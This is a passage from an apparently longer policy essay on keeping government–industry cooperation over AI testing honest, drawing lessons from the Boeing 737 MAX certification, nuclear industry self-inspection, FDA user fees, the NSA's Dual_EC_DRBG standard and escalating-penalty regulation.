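An American law could require tests before release without copying the Chinese system. It could limit the tests to dangers such as biological weapons, require the agency to publish its reasons for each refusal, and let an independent court overrule the agency. China's case is a stronger warning against vague standards and unexplained decisions than against compulsory testing. The United States can develop the same problems without such a law if officials make informal requests that companies are afraid to refuse.

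### Obedience in return for protection

Capture and state control can exist together. A government may want companies to obey requests that it could not easily put into law, while the companies want contracts, export licences, or protection from rivals and from strict rules. Each side can give the other what it wants while harming the public.

Suppose obeying a request costs a company 20, obedient companies receive protection worth 50, and a company that refuses suffers a punishment worth 40.

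| | Result of obeying | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection and punishment | +30 | −40 |
| Protection only | +30 | 0 |
| Punishment only | −20 | −40 |
| Neither | −20 | 0 |

The company does better by obeying as long as the government either punishes it for refusing or protects it for obeying. If a court stopped the punishments, the company would still obey to get the protection, and if Congress ended only the protection, it would still obey to avoid punishment. A reform aimed only at capture, or only at state control, might therefore change nothing.

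Chinese developers already work under a version of this bargain. They accept political control over their models and face little competition at home from ChatGPT or Claude, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer in China.

The American evidence is more mixed. OpenAI gained a Pentagon agreement on the day Anthropic lost one, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI asked for the ban. Much of the industry opposed it. Four technology trade groups supported Anthropic in the appeals court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Large companies apparently thought the government's new power threatened them more than a competitor's trouble helped them.

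The Pentagon office that helped punish one AI supplier, Anthropic, now takes advice from the founder of another, xAI. In September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology, under Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the case against it. The panel's leaders include Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

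Three watchdog groups have sued, claiming the panel breaks the law on open meetings and balanced membership. MITRE, the non-profit running the project, says submitting ideas to it gives companies no advantage in contracts. On 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, including drafts and text messages. Those records could show whether Musk or Luckey steered recommendations towards their own companies and whether officials asked for anything in return.

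## What do other industries show about keeping cooperation honest?

Aircraft makers, nuclear power companies and drug companies have worked closely with their regulators for decades. NIST wrote encryption standards with the NSA's help long before either agency dealt with AI developers. Official investigators and scholars have studied the failures and successes of these arrangements in far more detail than anyone has yet studied cooperation on AI.

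### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. The manufacturer still pays these employees, but they check designs against the FAA's rules on the agency's behalf. The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. The results looked excellent, with only one passenger dying in an accident on an American airline from 2010 to 2018.

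Boeing took on much more of this work as it developed the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

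Boeing employees acting for the FAA had information that might have changed its decision. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 one agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. FAA rules often did not require these employees to pass on what they knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure".

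The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture", but much of their evidence shows Boeing hiding information from the FAA, and an agency can be deceived without being captured. The evidence of capture is stronger where FAA managers knew the facts and still overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Even in those cases, a critic would have to show that Boeing's pressure, rather than an honest disagreement between engineers, decided the matter.

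Small fines had done little to change Boeing's conduct. In 2015 the company settled 13 FAA investigations for $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit during the years when most of the violations occurred, so the full $36 million came to about 45 cents for every $1,000 of that profit.

After the MAX crashes, the FAA used powers that hurt Boeing more than fines. It grounded the MAX, and it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and for each new 787 in 2022, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped production. The fines it sought for that incident and other alleged violations around the same time came to only $3.1 million (Fortune,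 2025).

Boeing regained its authority to issue certificates in stages. From September 2025, it and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing all of them, citing eight months of data on consistent production quality. Officials could apply this method to AI by repeating a random sample of a developer's own safety tests, then checking more or fewer of them depending on how well the results matched. The audits in the White House accord have no such check, because no agency has the job of repeating an auditor's work.

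### Nuclear power's private inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends its own staff, along with engineers from other companies, to inspect each plant and give it a confidential grade. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, which embarrasses those at the bottom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, carries out separate inspections and can close a plant.

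For *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over 100 interviews to study how safety at nuclear plants changed after the Three Mile Island accident. He found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and improved dramatically afterwards, and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was a major reason for the improvement. The title refers to his explanation that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave each company a selfish reason to care how the others ran their plants.

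Peer pressure had limits, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board. The company replaced its top managers, but only after the shutdown had cost it the plant's income.

Interviews can show how INPO worked, but they cannot separate its effect from the effect of the stricter federal rules that also followed the accident. Critics also thought the NRC had become too passive. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more of at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying problems "resolved" as early as 1978. A private inspectorate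 and a regulator can each assume the other is dealing with a problem.

AI developers also depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one would bring investigations and new laws for all. But most American power companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one would learn the other's commercial secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors who did not work for a rival.

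### Fees and deadlines in drug review

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reviews of new medicines, and in return the agency promised to work to deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. Fees paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews that year. A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it.

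The average time for a drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Those 14 months can matter a great deal to a patient waiting for a drug that works, and any harm from faster reviews has to be weighed against that gain.

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, found signs of such harm. He and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and counted how many later needed the most serious type of warning or left the market. The FDA said the study contained errors. Carpenter admitted some, said the agency's records had errors too, and published his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005.

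| | Number of drugs | Share with severe safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Other drugs | 226 | 5% |

These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result. The figures also cannot show that deadlines caused the problems. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and also do more harm later, even if nobody hurries. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, made a similar objection to a follow-up study that Carpenter published in 2012, saying it contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. The FDA had an interest in defending its record, but the objection is reasonable.

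If Carpenter is right, industry funding causes less trouble than the review deadlines companies get in return. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), he suggested more flexible reviews that depended less on deadlines and more on "stable growth in FDA resources". Governments could apply the same principle to AI testing by setting developers' fees in law without promising when a test will end. The June 2026 executive order does the opposite by giving testers a 30-day limit but no fee income to help them meet it.

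### The NSA's random numbers

In encryption, the NSA, a US security agency, improperly influenced a standard. Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers make them with random-number generators. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four approved generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

This generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not properly explain how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With that number and about 30 bytes of the generator's output, an eavesdropper could work out its internal state and predict all its later output, including future keys. The researchers did not claim that anyone had done this.

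NIST kept the generator in its standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from a revised draft in April 2014. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. No outsider has produced the secret number, so the case against the NSA rests on the leaked documents, the unexplained points and the NSA's promotion of a slow generator that few people had reason to want.

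NIST asked its outside advisory committee to investigate. In its 2014 report, the committee accepted that NIST should keep consulting the NSA, but said NIST must be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it when necessary, which meant hiring more cryptographers of its own.

Capture theory does not describe this case well, because industry gained little from the weakness. A standards body can lose its independence to another part of the government just as it can to a company. Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw because NIST had published the whole design. Outsiders can likewise examine the incident practices that NIST and the NSA issued in October 2026, but they cannot examine the NSA's classified benchmark for covered frontier models.

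### Do former industry staff make softer inspectors?

For *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite surveyed the government inspectors who checked whether Australian nursing homes met national standards. They found only limited evidence for the common belief that regulators who have worked in an industry are more sympathetic to it or less strict with it.

The study also separated three attitudes that people often treat as one: identifying with the industry, sympathising with a particular home's difficulties, and being reluctant to enforce the rules strictly. An inspector could have one without the others. A former matron might understand why a home was short of nurses and still mark it down for the shortage. She might also know where to look for hidden problems. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture arises more from particular situations than from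 a type of person who is prone to it.

A survey of one occupation in one country cannot settle the question for AI. The inspectors dealt with many homes, none of which could reward a favorable inspector with a very highly paid job. An AI tester deals with about half a dozen companies, several of which pay many times a government salary. So the survey is better evidence about hiring from the industry than about officials who hope to join it.

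### Penalties that rise in steps

Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres made two proposals for keeping cooperation honest in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). One is a ladder of penalties, which they drew as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom:

1. The regulator explains the fault and tries to persuade the company to fix it.
2. If that fails, it sends a formal warning.
3. It imposes a fine.
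4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It suspends the company's licence.
6. It revokes the licence, which closes the business.

The regulator uses tougher measures when a company resists and returns to milder ones when it cooperates. Companies that mean well get help rather than a lawsuit, and the others know in advance which measure the regulator will use next.

The middle steps matter because a regulator will rarely use a penalty that is far too large for the offence. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a test. If the only punishment is a closure costing it $500 million, and the company thinks there is a 1% chance officials would order it, the expected penalty is $5 million and the company gains by skipping the test. A $15 million fine that officials would impose nine times in ten has an expected cost of $13.5 million, which is enough to make the company run the test.

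The ladder can also limit capture, because an official who can impose moderate penalties has fewer excuses for doing nothing. If the agency publishes its decisions, five warnings in a row with no fine will be easy to notice.

Starting with persuasion and escalating to penalties can fail if the public depends on the company, as airlines around the world depend on Boeing, because officials may never use their strongest sanctions. They cannot begin to escalate if the company hides the fault, as happened with MCAS. Starting with persuasion may also be too slow for some dangers in AI. No penalty can retrieve a model's weights once a developer has published them, so for the gravest risks the regulator should be able to start with some of its strongest measures.

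### A third party in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite's other proposal, which they called tripartism, brings in a public-interest group such as a trade union, a patients' association or an environmental organisation. The group gets all the information the regulator has and a seat at its negotiations with the company. It can also sue or prosecute the company if the regulator does not.

A company that wanted a lenient deal would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. An official tempted to drop a case would know that the group had seen the file and could sue the company on its own. The arrangement also helps honest officials, because they have a witness if someone accuses them of giving in to the company.

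The industry might also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for its place if it grows too friendly with the industry. But competition may reward the group that attracts the most attention, and a group that needs donations might prefer a dramatic prosecution to getting a problem fixed quietly. The group may also lack the engineers to understand what it sees.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to applying tripartism to AI. A group with full access would see trade secrets, unfixed flaws and perhaps classified information, and would have to promise not to reveal them. It might then be unable to speak when the public most needed to hear from it. One compromise would let the group publish its verdict on whether the agency had acted properly, but not the technical details. A judge would settle disputes over what counted as a technical detail.

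### Six safeguards, applied to AI

These cases most strongly support having a credible penalty. Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO until the NRC closed the plant, and Boeing could treat its fines as a minor expense. CAISI has no penalties, while the EU AI Office has several. Because there are few frontier developers, officials will hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of customers rely on, so they need penalties between a fine and withdrawal. For example, they might bar a company from letting a model act as an agent until the company fixes a fault. They also have to act within days or weeks, because a fine imposed two years later will concern a model that hardly anyone still uses.

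The drug-review dispute supports independent funding, though less firmly, because nobody has proved that the deadlines did harm. Congress, not developers, funds CAISI, but it provides too little. A compulsory levy on developers could raise more, but with only half a dozen large payers, each would provide a big share of the budget and might expect favours in return. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing the budget for several years, regardless of how much the levy raised.

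Dual_EC_DRBG is the best example of why findings and methods should be published, because outsiders spotted its weakness years before NIST acted. DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the two congressmen who led the House inquiry into the 737 MAX, likewise urged the FAA to release the data behind any decision to let the aircraft fly again. INPO's confidentiality encouraged nuclear plants to be frank with its inspectors, but the public did not depend on INPO because the NRC published its own inspection reports. CAISI has stopped publishing, and it has no federal counterpart that publishes its own findings. AI testers need to keep their test questions secret, but they could still publish their conclusions.

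Rules on job moves should be narrow. Makkai and Braithwaite's results give little support for refusing to hire people from the industry. In Boeing's case, people worked for the company and the regulator at the same time, which is a more serious conflict. A sensible rule would forbid holding both roles at once, keep new officials away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and make departing officials wait before joining a company they had tested.

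Outsiders helped in two of the cases. The Microsoft researchers did so by reading a public document. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, activists who opposed new nuclear plants had to become experts in each plant's faults and in regulatory law, and their protests created whatever safety culture the industry had. The magazine sympathises with the activists and may give them too much credit. Outside critics of AI have a harder task, because they cannot examine an unreleased model and most cannot afford the computing power to study a large one. A government that wanted informed critics would have to give some of them access to unreleased models and the computing power to study large ones.

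None of the four cases properly tests court review. The best support for it comes from the AI industry, where a judge blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic within a month. But judges need a standard for judging a decision, and there is no agreed test yet for whether a model is safe enough to release. Without one, they will tend to defer to whichever official claims expertise, as the appeals court did to the Pentagon. Congress could help by defining the dangers that justify stopping a release, but it should expect to revise them often. Aviation had detailed safety rules, yet after the crashes both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with them.
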